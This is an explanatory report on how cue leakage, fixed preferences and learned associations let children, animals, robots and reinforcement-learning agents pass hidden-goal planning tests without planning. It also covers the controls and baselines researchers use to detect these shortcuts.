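# Cue leakage and shortcut solutions in hidden-goal planning tests

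## How a hidden-goal test works and what it is meant to show

A hidden-goal planning test requires a subject to prepare for a goal that it cannot perceive while preparing. Psychologists developed the method with children, apes and crows, and researchers can use it with software agents with little change.

One version of the test uses two rooms. In room A, an agent (a child, an ape, or a program steering a character through a simulated house) sees a locked box with a reward inside and a triangular keyhole, but no key. The agent then moves to room B, where it cannot see the box, and finds a triangular key and a square key, of which it may take only one. Some time later, it returns to room A and tries the key it brought. On other trials the box has a square keyhole, so neither key is right every time.

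The test has an exposure stage, a choice stage and a use stage, and researchers score the choice. The moment of choice is the decision point. A hidden goal is one the agent cannot perceive at the decision point, though it may have perceived it earlier, as it did here in room A. Researchers hope to detect planning, which means choosing an action by working out what it will lead to, given a represented goal.

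In *A novel test of flexible planning in relation to executive function*, Miller, Frohnwieser and colleagues (2020) ran a very similar test with 87 children aged three to five. Each child looked for ten seconds at a device with a sticker inside. On one trial the device was a clear tube that could be emptied with a pencil, and on another it was a feeder that released the sticker when someone dropped in a paperclip. The child waited in a second location, chose between a pencil and a paperclip, waited again and went back to the device. Over two test trials, four-year-olds averaged 1.50 correct choices and five-year-olds 1.48. Three-year-olds averaged 1.10, which is not reliably better than guessing.

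A delay before the choice makes the agent rely on its memory of the exposure, while a delay after the choice separates it from the payoff. Scarf, Smith and Stuart (2014) point out in *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* that most studies of children have put the delay before the choice and studies of apes have put it after, which makes their results harder to compare. Miller and colleagues used both delays, one of two minutes and one of five.

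### Chance level

An agent that guesses evenly among n items picks the right one with probability 1/n. This chance level is 50% with two keys and about 17% with six, so a single correct choice between two keys is very weak evidence. With two keys and ten trials, a guesser gets eight or more right about 5.5% of the time, so nine is the lowest score that meets the usual 5% threshold. With more items, fewer correct choices are needed. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) offered crows five objects, so five correct choices in ten were enough.

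Studies of children more often test each child in a group only once. In *Foresight beyond the very next event*, Redshaw and Suddendorf (2013) gave 24 four-year-olds two kinds of problem, one of which was a box with a triangular keyhole that a square key would not open. After 15 minutes of unrelated play in another room, the child put one of six items into a bucket, knowing that the bucket would go back to the first room when a five-minute sand-timer ran out. Half the children chose correctly, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. When the children chose straight after seeing the problem, without being able to look back at it, 91.7% were right, so the problems were easy.

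Half the children chose correctly, but some may have guessed. If a share p of them knew the answer and the others guessed evenly, then p + (1 − p)/6 = 0.5, so p is 40%. The children's explanations suggest a lower figure, though explanations from four-year-olds may be unreliable. Six of the 24 mentioned the item's future use, and all six had chosen correctly. Of the other 18, six had chosen correctly, a rate not reliably above chance.

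The figure 1/n also assumes that each option is correct equally often. Suppose the triangular box is in room A on eight trials out of ten. An agent that always takes the triangular key then scores 80% without remembering anything. Researchers can guard against this by counterbalancing, which means making each object, place or cue correct equally often across trials. They can also test a blind baseline, an agent denied the information the task is supposed to require (here, one that never saw room A before choosing). Its score measures how well an agent can do without that information.

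### The spoon test

The two-room design comes from a children's story. In 2005 the psychologist Endel Tulving retold an Estonian tale in which a girl dreams of a birthday party with chocolate pudding. Every guest must bring a spoon, and she has none, so she can only watch. The next evening she goes to bed with a spoon in her hand. Tulving believed that only humans can relive past events and imagine future ones in this way. He proposed the story as the model for a test and, as Scarf and colleagues recount, accepted that an animal passing an equivalent version would refute his claim. In the spoon test, a subject must collect a tool in one place for a problem it will meet later in another.

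The story depends on the girl having no use for a spoon in her bedroom. If the pudding had been on the bedside table, picking up a spoon would have been ordinary tool use, which many animals manage. Redshaw and Suddendorf list four criteria for a sound test. One is the separation of places and times, "to avoid cuing to the answer". The others are single trials, novel problems and problems from more than one domain.

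In an early ape study, *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Mulcahy and Call had bonobos and orangutans pick tools for an apparatus they could reach only an hour later. Scarf and colleagues treat the result with caution because the apes could see the apparatus while they picked, and the sight of it may have prompted their choice. In a further experiment in the original study, the apes could succeed without seeing the apparatus during selection, which partly answers this concern.

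Even adults choose the right tools more often when they can see the problem. In *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, Martin-Ordas (2020) put a treat at the bottom of a narrow container under a sheet of foil, so that getting it out took one tool to pierce the foil and another to hook the treat. Before trying anything, 67% of the adults selected the right pair when the container was in view, compared with 27% when it was in another room. Martin-Ordas suspects that the adults in the harder condition were saving effort, since they could always go back for another tool. Whatever the reason, a score from a test with the goal in view is a poor guide to performance with the goal hidden.

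### Clever Hans

A test can hide the goal and still reveal the answer. The classic demonstration is Hans, a horse that answered questions about arithmetic, dates and music by tapping a hoof. His owner was Wilhelm von Osten, a Berlin schoolteacher. In 1904 an official commission looked for trickery and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied two conditions and reported the results in *Clever Hans* (English edition 1911).

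Pfungst first tested whether Hans's accuracy depended on the questioner knowing the answer. He showed Hans number cards that nobody else present could see, and the horse tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that no human knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when Pfungst immediately repeated each sum with questioners who knew the answer.

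Then Pfungst varied whether the horse could see the questioner. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 2 of the 35 tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made involuntarily when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw it.

Each of these comparisons has a control condition, a version of the test that keeps everything the same except the feature being tested. The horse, the sum and the yard stayed the same, and only the questioner's knowledge changed. Most controls researchers have since devised for planning tests follow this pattern.

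Pfungst's results also show that a control that only partly removes a cue can make it look as if the subject doesn't use that cue. The blinders von Osten first supplied were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans was right in 72% of those doubtful tests, but in only 24% of the 25 tests in which he clearly saw nothing. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as unseen. Pooling the two groups gives an "unseen" score of about 53%, which makes the horse appear to manage fairly well without looking.

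In another series, on days of the week, Hans got 4 of 14 dates right although the questioner did not know the answers. The horse's keeper, who was standing by, knew those four answers. Hans also tended to tap three whatever the question, so an occasional correct "three" meant little.

### Four ways to take the right key

Some notation helps to separate the routes to a correct choice. Let G be the goal, here opening whichever box waits in room A. M is the agent's memory of the exposure. O is everything it can perceive at the decision point: the keys, where they lie, the walls, the face of anyone present. A is the action, the key it takes. The experimenter wants M to be the agent's only link to G. That requires O, taken alone, to leave each of the n keys equally likely to be correct:

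P(key k is correct | O) = 1/n, for every key k.

**Leakage.** When this condition fails, the agent can get the answer from its surroundings, and A depends on O alone. Cue leakage is information available at the decision point that reveals the goal or correct choice the test was designed to hide. Hans's questioners gave away the answer by moving their heads. In the two-room test, an experimenter might glance at the triangular key or always put the correct key on the left. The agent could then choose correctly without knowing that there is a box.

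**Fixed preference.** An agent with a fixed preference chooses the same object (A) whatever the current goal (G), and it scores well whenever that object is usually the right answer. Past reward can create such a preference. Dickerson, Ainge and Seed taught children to work one vending machine with a triangular token and another with a square one, then took the triangle machine away. According to the University of St Andrews' *Are four-year-olds able to plan for the future?*, most five- to seven-year-olds later chose the square token, but four-year-olds were just as likely to take the useless triangle. The four-year-olds could have passed a test in which only one object on the tray had ever earned a reward. Associative models of tool choice, such as the one in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, apply similar reasoning to apes.

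An agent may remember the box and still choose by **conditional association** instead of planning. It has learned a rule that links a remembered goal or apparatus directly to one object, such as a triangular hole to a triangular key. The agent then looks up A from M, as in a table, without working out consequences. Atance, Ayson and Martin-Ordas (2023), in *Moving beyond "Spoon" tasks*, think that children could pass many spoon tests this way, using a link as general as "keys open locks". They argue that using keys of different shapes does not rule this out, because a child can link the shape of the hole to the shape of the key after seeing the box once.

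**Planning.** The planning agent also starts from M, but it uses M to represent the goal and combines that with its knowledge of what its actions do. It estimates P(box opens | a, M) for each key a and takes the key with the highest probability. It chooses the triangular key because it predicts that key will turn the lock.

A shortcut is any way of choosing correctly without planning for the hidden goal. Leakage, fixed preference and conditional association are all shortcuts, but they need different controls. An agent that relies on leaked cues or a fixed preference does not need M, so a blind baseline, in which the agent never visits room A before choosing, exposes both: the agent does just as well. The baseline does not detect conditional association, which does use M. On boxes the agent has practised with, a good lookup table and a good planner take the same key every time, so more trials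 with those boxes cannot distinguish them.

This standard for planning is less demanding than Tulving's. Martin-Ordas cautions that a child who picks the key may know only that it is useful for the box *now*, without representing any future event. Such a child could still be working out consequences from a remembered goal, which would count as planning here. A choice between two keys seems a poor way to test whether anyone also "pre-experiences" the return to room A.

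### Goals the agent has not met

For an AI agent, the difference between these routes matters in practice because testers usually want to predict how the agent will behave in situations the test left out. A held-out goal is a goal, or a pairing of goal and tool, that the agent never encountered in training. For example, suppose room A now contains a box with no keyhole, whose lid opens when something heavy lands on a platform, and room B contains the triangular key and a stone.

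An agent that relied on leaked cues will follow any cues in the new setting and guess if there are none. One with a fixed preference for the triangular key will take the key again. One that uses a lookup table will find no entry for platforms. Only the planner has a reason to take the stone, provided it knows that stones are heavy and that weight moves the platform. All four agents could have scored the same on the original boxes, so that score helps predict performance on the new box only if it came from planning.

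Testers need to choose the held-out goal carefully, though. An agent that has learned "take the key that looks like the hole" will handle a star-shaped keyhole it has never seen, so a tester who changes only the shapes may mistake this rule for planning. The platform box is a better test because resemblance doesn't help the agent there. Failure on it is harder to interpret than success, since an agent that plans but has mistaken beliefs about stones will also leave the stone behind.

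## Cues that remain when the agent chooses

Moving the box to another room hides it only if no cues to it remain around the agent. That is hard to arrange in a simulated world, partly because an agent that can move has some control over what it perceives when it chooses.

### The column in ViZDoom

ViZDoom is a research platform based on the 1993 shooting game *Doom*. Beeching, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget*, used it for a task they called "Two color correlation". The agent starts in a maze full of red and green objects, with a red or green totem at the centre. It begins with 100 points of health and loses one at every time step. Collecting an object of the totem's colour adds 25 points, and collecting one of the other colour takes 25 away, so an agent that picks at random soon runs out of health. The intended solution is to find the totem and remember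 its colour for the rest of the episode.

Beeching and colleagues trained an agent with a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each time step to the next. In mazes new to the agent, it survived an average of 1,941 steps with 10% of the walls kept and 1,128 with 70% kept. In one episode the internal state changed abruptly at step 21, when the totem first came into view, and they took this as a sign that the agent had learned to store the colour. But they ran no agent without memory for comparison, and seeing a red totem will change a network's internal activity whether or not the network stores anything.

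*Explain My Surprise* (Sorokin, Buzun and colleagues, 2022) describes preliminary runs of a memoryless agent on this task. The agent learned to keep the totem (which the paper calls a column) in sight at all times, even in a room full of walls that blocked the view from many angles. The paper gives no score for this agent. An agent that can see the totem and the objects together can match colours as it goes, without remembering anything.

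They therefore changed the task so that the column vanishes after step 45 of an episode that can last 1,050 steps, and the room has far fewer walls. They also withheld from the agent its current health and the rewards it had received. An agent that can see its health rise after touching a green object learns the right colour without looking at the column.

In the new version, an agent that could attend to the last 100 steps survived to the end, while the same kind of agent with an 8-step window learned no reasonable policy. A task that needs memory should produce that pattern. But two recurrent agents also did no better than random, so a low score here may only mean that training failed. It is also unclear how the 100-step agent survived after the column left its window around step 145. The network may have passed the colour forward, or the agent may have seen which colour it had been collecting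 recently and kept collecting it.

### Smaller leaks

The column stood in plain view, but less visible cues can also reveal a goal. In a simulated two-room test, a corner of the box might show through the doorway, or its shadow might fall across the floor of room B. A network trained on millions of frames can learn to use a few pixels that differ between the two kinds of box, even if a person watching the screen might never notice them.

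The way a scene is built can also leave cues. A program might always load the correct key last, or drop it from slightly higher so that it is still settling in the first frame. In tests with animals, the cues are often smells. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019), which describes a simulated arena for tests borrowed from animal psychology, lists removing such cues as a design principle and gives odours in a maze as the example. Background scenery can also be a cue. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) points out that DMLab, an older set of maze tasks, has a skyline on the horizon. An agent can tell its location from the skyline at any moment, so the tasks do not test whether it remembers where it is.

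In a text environment, words can give away the correct choice, as a shadow can in a visual one. Suppose a language model plays the two-room test by reading descriptions and typing commands. The description of room B might always mention the correct key first, or give it an extra adjective. The program might expose an internal name such as "key_target", or print a score that goes up when the model picks up the right key. The health readout in ViZDoom was a leak like the score, because it showed the consequences of a choice before the agent had finished choosing.

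### Position as a cue

An agent can also store the answer in its own position. In a standard memory task for robots, a signal on the left or right of a corridor shows which way to turn at the end. A robot without memory can solve the task by moving towards the signal and then following the nearest wall round the corner.

Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, tried to rule this out with a maze that had two junctions and four destinations. Two green signals in the first corridor showed which two turns to make. They evolved simulated robots over thousands of generations, keeping the controllers that got closest to the right destination. The best robots whose networks always responded the same way to the same sensor readings still reached the correct destination in 71.7% of 600 trials, compared with 25% expected from guessing.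 The best robots of the two types with internal memory reached it in 92.8% and 96.3%.

The memoryless robot shifted sideways in response to each signal, so it arrived at the first junction in a different position for each destination. Its position there affected which way it turned and how tightly, and so where it ended up in the second corridor. Its position in the second corridor then determined its second turn. A small neural network could predict the eventual destination with 84% accuracy from the robot's position and heading 40 cm before the first junction.

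An agent in the two-room test might similarly leave room A along the left wall after seeing a triangular keyhole and along the right wall after seeing a square one, then take whichever key goes with its position in room B. A blind baseline misses this shortcut because an agent that never entered room A could not have positioned itself this way. A memoryless agent that did visit room A can reveal it, so testers need both baselines.

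### How much a leak is worth

Let O again be everything the agent perceives at the decision point, and G the goal. A memoryless agent does best by choosing, for each observation, the goal that the observation makes most likely. If each goal has one correct key, its accuracy is the average over O of the highest P(G | O):

best memoryless accuracy = Σₒ P(O = o) × max_g P(G = g | O = o).

Suppose the two boxes are equally likely, and that in 30% of the trials with each box, a shadow falls into room B and reveals the box's shape. A memoryless agent can always be right in those trials but has to guess in the other 70%, so its best accuracy is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The score to beat is therefore 65% rather than 50%. An agent that scores 80% must have been right in at least 71% of the trials without a shadow, which is some evidence of memory.

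The absence of a cue can be informative too. Suppose only the triangular box is tall enough to cast a shadow into room B, and it does so in 60% of its trials. A shadow still appears in 30% of all trials, but the absence of a shadow now makes the square box more likely. An agent that takes the triangular key when it sees a shadow and the square key otherwise is right 80% of the time.

When O carries no information about G, the formula gives chance level. *Skills in Weights, Memory in Code* (2026) describes the same limit for robots: if different histories end in the same camera image but require different actions, a policy that receives only the image has to average over those actions and cannot match an expert. Sorokin and colleagues build their training method on a related quantity, the uncertainty about an outcome given the current observation minus the uncertainty that would remain with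 a perfect memory. While the column is in view, the difference is small, so training does little to make the agent develop a memory.

### Looking for leaks with a classifier

Testers seldom know these probabilities, but they can estimate them with a classifier, a program that learns to predict a label from data. Over many trials, they record everything the agent receives at the decision point, including inputs besides the image, such as speed or health, and label each record with the goal. They train the classifier on some of the trials and measure its accuracy on the rest. With two equally likely goals, accuracy reliably above 50% means the goal has leaked. Accuracy of 50% is weaker evidence that it has not, since a better classifier or more data might reveal a cue that the first classifier missed.

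The records have to come from the trained agent itself, because P(O) depends on how the agent behaves. A scripted agent that wanders round the ViZDoom maze might have the column in view in 10% of its frames. A perfect classifier would score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% across all its frames, and the designer might decide that the leak hardly matters. If a trained agent keeps the column in view in 95% of its frames, the same classifier scores 97.5%. Agents trained for reward tend to find such cues, so frames recorded before training make the leak look smaller than it is.

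Leak checks on existing datasets can therefore be misleading. Pasukonis and colleagues released 30,000 recorded runs for each of two maze sizes, all from a scripted policy that walked to random points. They avoided trained agents to keep the data varied and fair to different methods. That makes sense for comparing how well models represent a maze, but we would learn little from a leak check on those recordings about the views a trained agent seeks out.

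Frames from a trained agent can reveal the goal through the agent's own behaviour. An agent that remembers the triangular keyhole may already be turning towards the triangular key when the tester records the frame, so the classifier can read the goal off the agent's heading even though the agent got it from memory. A high classifier score shows that the frame contains information about the goal, but testers have to remove that information to find out whether the agent depends on it.

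### Agents with less and more information

Another way to check a test is to compare agents that receive different amounts of information. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls an environment "memory improvable" if agents with more information about its state outperform agents with less, other things being roughly equal. One example is Battleship, a game in which a player fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. The least informed agent learns only whether its last shot hit. A second sees a grid of all its past hits and misses, which is what a perfect memory would give it. A third also sees the ships. The first agent's performance is a floor, and the second's is a ceiling that an agent with a good memory should be able to reach.

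For the two-room test, the floor is a memoryless agent and the ceiling is an agent that can see the box while it chooses. If they score 65% and 95%, an agent with memory that scores 80% has closed half the gap. A memoryless agent that nearly matches the ceiling means that the test isn't hiding the goal. (Its score may also exceed chance because some answers are simply commoner in the data, which is a separate problem from leakage.)

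The "other things equal" condition often fails. Tao and colleagues looked at a popular group of simulated movement tasks that hide either the positions or the speeds of a body's parts. On several of these, recurrent agents given partial information beat memoryless agents given full information. The type of network evidently mattered more on those tasks than the missing information, so the comparison is weak evidence about memory.

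*Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tests robots on tasks in which similar-looking scenes call for different actions. A system with memory called SEEK succeeded 89% of the time and another memory-based system 47%, compared with 13% for π0.5, a robot policy that acts without stored history. These systems differ in more than memory, so it is unclear how much of the gap memory explains. *RMBench* (2026) isolates the effect of memory more cleanly by using a policy whose memory components researchers can remove one at a time. A component's usefulness depended on whether the same information was already available elsewhere in the policy.

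In one task in *ActiveArena* (2026), a robot has to inspect the colour on the back of an object, turn the object round again and put it in the matching area. π0.5, a memoryless policy, kept going back to inspect the colour and never placed the object. The memoryless agent in ViZDoom also kept looking, but this helped because it could look at the column and collect objects at the same time.

Agents that process a long stretch of past input complicate the idea of a memoryless baseline. When a language model chooses a key, the description of room A may still be in the text it is reading. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, warn that an agent can appear to have long-term memory because the task allows a shortcut or because the event still lies within its context, the span of past steps it can process at once. They count the steps from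 the end of an informative event to the moment the agent needs it, and add one:

ξ = t_recall − t_event − Δt + 1,

where t_event is the step at which the event begins and Δt is its duration. If ξ is no larger than the context length K, they call the ability short-term memory, and if it is larger, long-term memory. A task tests memory at all only if every such ξ in it is greater than 1. By keeping the column in view, the ViZDoom agent brought ξ down to 1.

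### Cutting off the view

A blackout is the simplest way to remove visual cues. In the Animal-AI arena, an experimenter can switch off the lights, and the software then sends the agent a black image. The agent still senses its own speed, so hiding everything requires blanking that input too. The vanishing column was more selective, removing one object and leaving the rest of the room visible.

Psychologists have long used a similar test with monkeys, called the delayed-response task. A monkey watches an experimenter put food in one of two wells and cover both. An opaque screen then comes down for five to ten seconds. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review, gives the standard interpretation that the monkey has no visual information about the answer during the delay and so must hold it in mind. That conclusion follows only if the monkey doesn't lean towards the correct well during the delay, since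 its posture could then preserve the answer.

Rats do use their bodies in this way. In a common memory test, a rat presses one of two levers, waits, and then earns food by pressing the other. *Trial-unique, delayed nonmatching-to-location (TUNL)* notes the long-standing criticism that the rat can turn towards the correct lever straight away and stay there. The TUNL task addresses this with a touchscreen. As *Dissociation between memory retention across a delay and pattern separation* describes it, the rat touches one lit square out of fourteen, and after the delay has to choose between that square and a new one. The new square can be any of the other thirteen, so the rat cannot know which location to face while it waits. It could still hover near the old square and then avoid it, so the developers of TUNL filmed rats in conditions that should have encouraged such tricks. Only two of 18 candidate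 behaviours significantly helped.

Experimenters can also make the animal move. In TUNL, the rat has to go to the back of the chamber before the delay begins. In *Impulsive Choice Predicts Poor Working Memory in Male Rats*, rats had to press a lever on the rear wall during the delay.

With a simulated agent, a tester can reset the pose directly. After the exposure, the program moves the agent to a random position and heading, chosen independently of the goal, and sets its speed to zero. If the agent's input includes its previous action, the program clears that too. A scripted exposure can also help. In two tasks in *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a fixed routine sweeps the robot from left to right across the scene before the learned policy takes over. If the routine always ends in the same pose, the policy's starting pose contains no information about the goal.

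Carvalho and Nolfi ran a harsher version of this check by moving each robot, partway through a trial, into a position that belonged to a different destination. The memoryless robot and the simpler of the two memory robots then went to the new destination in 98% of cases. The simpler memory robot was still steering by its position, despite its 92.8% success rate. Only the robot with the recurrent network often got back on course, in 60% of cases.

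### Hidden mechanisms and handlers

The people running the test can leak the answer themselves. In *Search Behavior in Goat (Capra hircus) Kids*, Vas, Chojnacki and Andersen (2019) studied whether six-week-old goats could find a bucket of milk that had slid behind one of two screens. An experimenter outside the pen moved the bucket by pulling a wire through a hole in the wall, so the goats never saw a hand touch it. Following a list drawn up in advance, the experimenter moved it left in about half the trials and right in the others. Both screens were splashed with milk so that smell favoured neither.

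Vas and colleagues also scored each goat's choice at a line 30 cm in front of the screens, the last point from which the goat could not see behind them, and counted any later change of direction as a mistake. In the hardest version, the bucket slid into a box and the box then moved behind a screen. The goats that reached this version chose correctly in 83% of trials.

A second experimenter held each goat facing the screens, released it, then stood still and looked away until it had chosen. But she was there when the bucket moved and could have known where it went. She might have released one side of the goat slightly earlier without realising it. The experimenters did not know which prenatal treatment each goat had received, which protects comparisons between treatment groups but does not prevent cues to the bucket's location. It would be safer for the handler to keep her eyes shut until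 the bucket had stopped, because she could not then reveal its location, as Pfungst found with Hans when questioners did not know the answer.

### Is posture a kind of memory?

Researchers disagree about whether an animal that uses its posture as a reminder is remembering or avoiding the need to remember. *Normal Performance of Fmr1 Mice on a Touchscreen Delayed Nonmatching to Position* takes the strict view that in a valid test of working memory, performance should get worse as the delay gets longer, and the animal should not be able to reduce how much it must remember by positioning its body.

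Carvalho and Nolfi are more sympathetic to the strategy, which they call cognitive offloading and compare to crossing two fingers so as not to forget something. They also dispute that it stops real memory from developing. When they made the corridors too narrow for robots to store anything in their position, most of the evolved robots could reach only one of the four destinations. Frequent random shoves during evolution also produced poor robots. But when they applied the shoves in only half the trials, the best robot solved the maze well and usually recovered from being moved, even after being held in the wrong place for three seconds. This is fairly good evidence that relying on position helped memory to evolve in this maze, though it doesn't show how a tester should interpret a high score.

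An experiment with pigs suggests that an animal may use both memory and posture to choose its turn. In *Testing spatial working memory in pigs using an automated T-maze* (2023), Allen, Murphy and colleagues rewarded nine pigs for turning the opposite way from their previous turn, after a wait in the start area. The pigs were right 95.6% of the time after 5 seconds, 86.3% after one minute, 77.1% after two and 64.1% after four. After short waits, a pig's position and head direction in the start area differed depending on whether it would next turn left or right. After long waits they did not, yet the pigs still beat the 50% expected by chance. Posture therefore probably doesn't explain the four-minute score. It may explain part of the five-second score, in which case some of the decline with delay comes from losing the posture cue rather than from forgetting.

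Whether an agent's posture leaks a cue in a planning test depends on what the posture encodes. The memoryless robot's position encoded a route, which the robot could follow without representing the destination. An agent that stands on the left of room B because of what it saw in room A, and then takes the nearest key, is doing the same, and this counts as cue leakage even though the agent created the cue. If the program shuffles the keys after the agent has taken up its position, that position can no longer indicate a particular key. At most it can stand for "triangular box", and the agent still has to use that to find the right key. It might do so by planning or by a learned rule, just as it might with an internal memory. Testers can measure how much an agent relies on its position by comparing its scores with and without a pose reset.

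## Choosing a tool because it was rewarded before

Even after a tester removes every cue from room B and resets the agent's pose, the agent may take the triangular key for a reason unrelated to the box, such as having been rewarded for taking it before. Critics raise this objection to two of the best-known studies of planning in animals, one on apes and one on ravens. In both, the experimenters taught the animals to get food with an object, then scored how often they picked it from a set of objects that had never earned them a reward.

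### Apes with tubes and hooks

In *Apes save tools for future use*, Mulcahy and Call trained bonobos and orangutans to get food by inserting a tube into an apparatus, and to pull in an out-of-reach bottle with a hook. Each ape had at least 11 training trials with the tube or five with the hook before its first test with that tool.

In a test trial, the experimenters blocked access to the baited apparatus and gave the ape five minutes with two suitable and six unsuitable tools. They then ushered it into a waiting room and removed any tools it had left behind. The ape returned an hour later and could get the food if it had brought a suitable tool. In a second experiment, the wait was 14 hours.

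An ape that picks one tool at random picks a suitable one 25% of the time. It also has to carry the tool out and bring it back. Scarf and colleagues assume that an ape with no foresight would do so half the time, which puts chance at about 13% for the whole trial. The 50% is a guess, and the result depends on it. In the one-hour test with the tube, six apes succeeded in 42 of 96 trials, or 44%. An orangutan called Dokana succeeded in 15 of 16 trials, and a bonobo called Joey in only two. Scientific American reported that a bonobo called Kuno succeeded in 8 of 12 trials with the overnight wait.

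An ape that took both tests faced 28 trials in which a tube was the correct choice. None of the other objects on offer had ever produced food. An ape that had come to prefer tubes would therefore have done well without thinking about the apparatus, and each success gave it another reward for choosing a tube.

### Ravens with stones and tokens

Kabadayi and Osvath, in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), tested five hand-raised ravens. They chose tool use and bartering because ravens do not habitually use tools and nobody has seen them barter in the wild, so an instinct for hiding food could not explain success. The birds had five trials to learn that a stone of a certain size opened a box of food, and 35 to learn that a person would trade food for a particular token, a bottle cap. They could also play with the objects that later served as distractors,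 and found that these were useless.

The next day in the stone task, the raven saw the baited box but had no stone. The experimenters took the box away while the bird watched. An hour later, in a different place, they offered the raven a tray holding the stone and three distractors. They brought the box back 15 minutes after the raven chose. The token task followed the same plan, but with the bartering experimenter in place of the box and three trays offered in quick succession. In some later tests, the tray also held a less attractive piece of food that the raven could eat at once.

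| Test, in the order the ravens took them | Chance level | Stone chosen | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute wait | 25% | 50 of 56 (89%) | 143 of 144 (99%) |
| 15-minute wait, food on the tray | 20% | 31 of 42 (74%) | 41 of 56 (73%) |
| 17-hour wait | 25% | 17 of 18 (94%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| No wait, food on the tray | 20% | 42 of 42 (100%) | 56 of 56 (100%) |

These scores are far above chance, and Kabadayi and Osvath report that the ravens did better than four-year-olds in a comparable test. The comparison is unfair to the children because Redshaw and Suddendorf required problems that were new to the child, whereas each raven had already earned food with the stone five times or with the token 35 times.

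The stone was the correct choice in every trial of the stone task, as was the token in the token task. In the stone task, the ravens saw the baited box without a stone only before their first trial. They kept choosing the stone in the other 13 trials of the first test, with no new reminder of the goal. They could have done so because they remembered the box or just because they had come to value stones.

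### How value spreads back from the food

An animal can come to value an object it cannot eat, even when the food arrives an hour after it picks up the object. The usual explanation is conditioned reinforcement, in which a neutral thing that precedes reward becomes rewarding itself. Clicker training depends on this process. A rabbit that has often heard a click just before being fed will learn new behaviours that produce only the click.

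Johan Lind, an ethologist at Stockholm University, asked in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018) whether this process could account for the ape and raven results. He used a model he had published earlier with colleagues, in which an animal perceives a stimulus S, performs a behaviour B and then perceives a new stimulus S′. The animal stores two kinds of number. The value of an action, v(S→B), estimates how good it is to do B on perceiving S. The value of a stimulus, w(S), estimates how good it is to be perceiving S at all. Some stimuli, such as food, also have an inborn value u. After each step, both stored numbers move towards the value of what came next:

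Δv(S→B) = αᵥ [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α_w [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

The learning rates αᵥ and α_w set how far the estimates move toward each new experience. At a rate of 1, the new experience replaces the old estimate, and at 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way.

The animal then chooses between its possible behaviours by a rule called softmax:

P(B | S) = exp(β v(S→B)) / Σ exp(β v(S→B′)),

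where the sum runs over every behaviour B′ available. With β = 0 the animal chooses at random, and with a large β it nearly always takes the action with the highest value. In between, it prefers better actions but sometimes tries others.

In these equations, the animal has one number for each object and tends to take the object with the highest number when the tray appears. It does not use any memory of the apparatus or compare what each object would do there, and nothing in the equations represents a future event. In this report's terms, this is a fixed preference, although experience can change it.

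### Three rewards are enough

A small example shows how quickly such a preference can form. Suppose both learning rates are 0.5, the food is worth 1, and every stored value starts at 0. In each training trial, the animal takes the tool, reaches the apparatus, uses the tool and gets the food.

The first time, taking the tool leads to the apparatus, which has no value yet, so v(take tool) stays at 0. Using the tool then leads to food, and w(apparatus) rises to 0.5. The second time, the apparatus already has a value of 0.5, so v(take tool) rises halfway to that value, to 0.25, and w(apparatus) then rises to 0.75. The third time, v(take tool) rises halfway from 0.25 to 0.75, reaching 0.5.

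Now the animal sees a tray with the tool and three distractors whose values are still 0. With β = 5, it takes the tool with probability

e^2.5 / (e^2.5 + 3) ≈ 12.18 / 15.18 ≈ 80%.

| Training sequences completed | w(apparatus) | v(take tool) | Probability of taking the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 91% |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 95% |

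These parameters are convenient rather than realistic, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The apparatus gains value first and the tool gains it one repetition later. After that, the animal chooses the tool over the distractors more and more often. The 80% applies to the first test trial, before the animal has experienced a delay or learned anything from the test.

If we delete the second equation and drop the stimulus value w from the first, the apparatus never gains value, so v(take tool) stays at 0 however long training lasts, and the animal keeps choosing at random. Researchers who rule out "associative learning" because the correct choice brings no immediate reward are ruling out only this simpler version. Lind thinks many studies have made that mistake.

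### Simulated apes and ravens

Lind used the model to simulate both studies, with 500 animals in each. Both simulations used learning rates of 0.2, β = 1, a value of 6 for the main food and 2 for the less attractive food, and a starting value of 1 for every action. He took the training trials and rewards from the published procedures. The raven paper did not report exactly how much experience the birds had with useless objects, so he assumed five unrewarded tries.

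The simulated animals chose the trained object well above chance, as the real ones had. Simulated apes improved over the one-hour and overnight tests with the tube, then got worse when the hook became the right tool, as the real apes had. Simulated ravens did better than simulated apes, and Lind attributes this to the ravens having had more training and having learned that the distractors were worthless. When he removed the stimulus values, the model reproduced neither study.

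The fall in the apes' scores with the hook may mean that they had chosen the earlier tool because it was rewarded. An ape that understood that it would need a tool on its return could have applied this to the hook straight away. But the hook test was also the one in which the apes could not see the apparatus while choosing, and pulling in a bottle may have been harder than using a tube. Either difference could also explain the drop.

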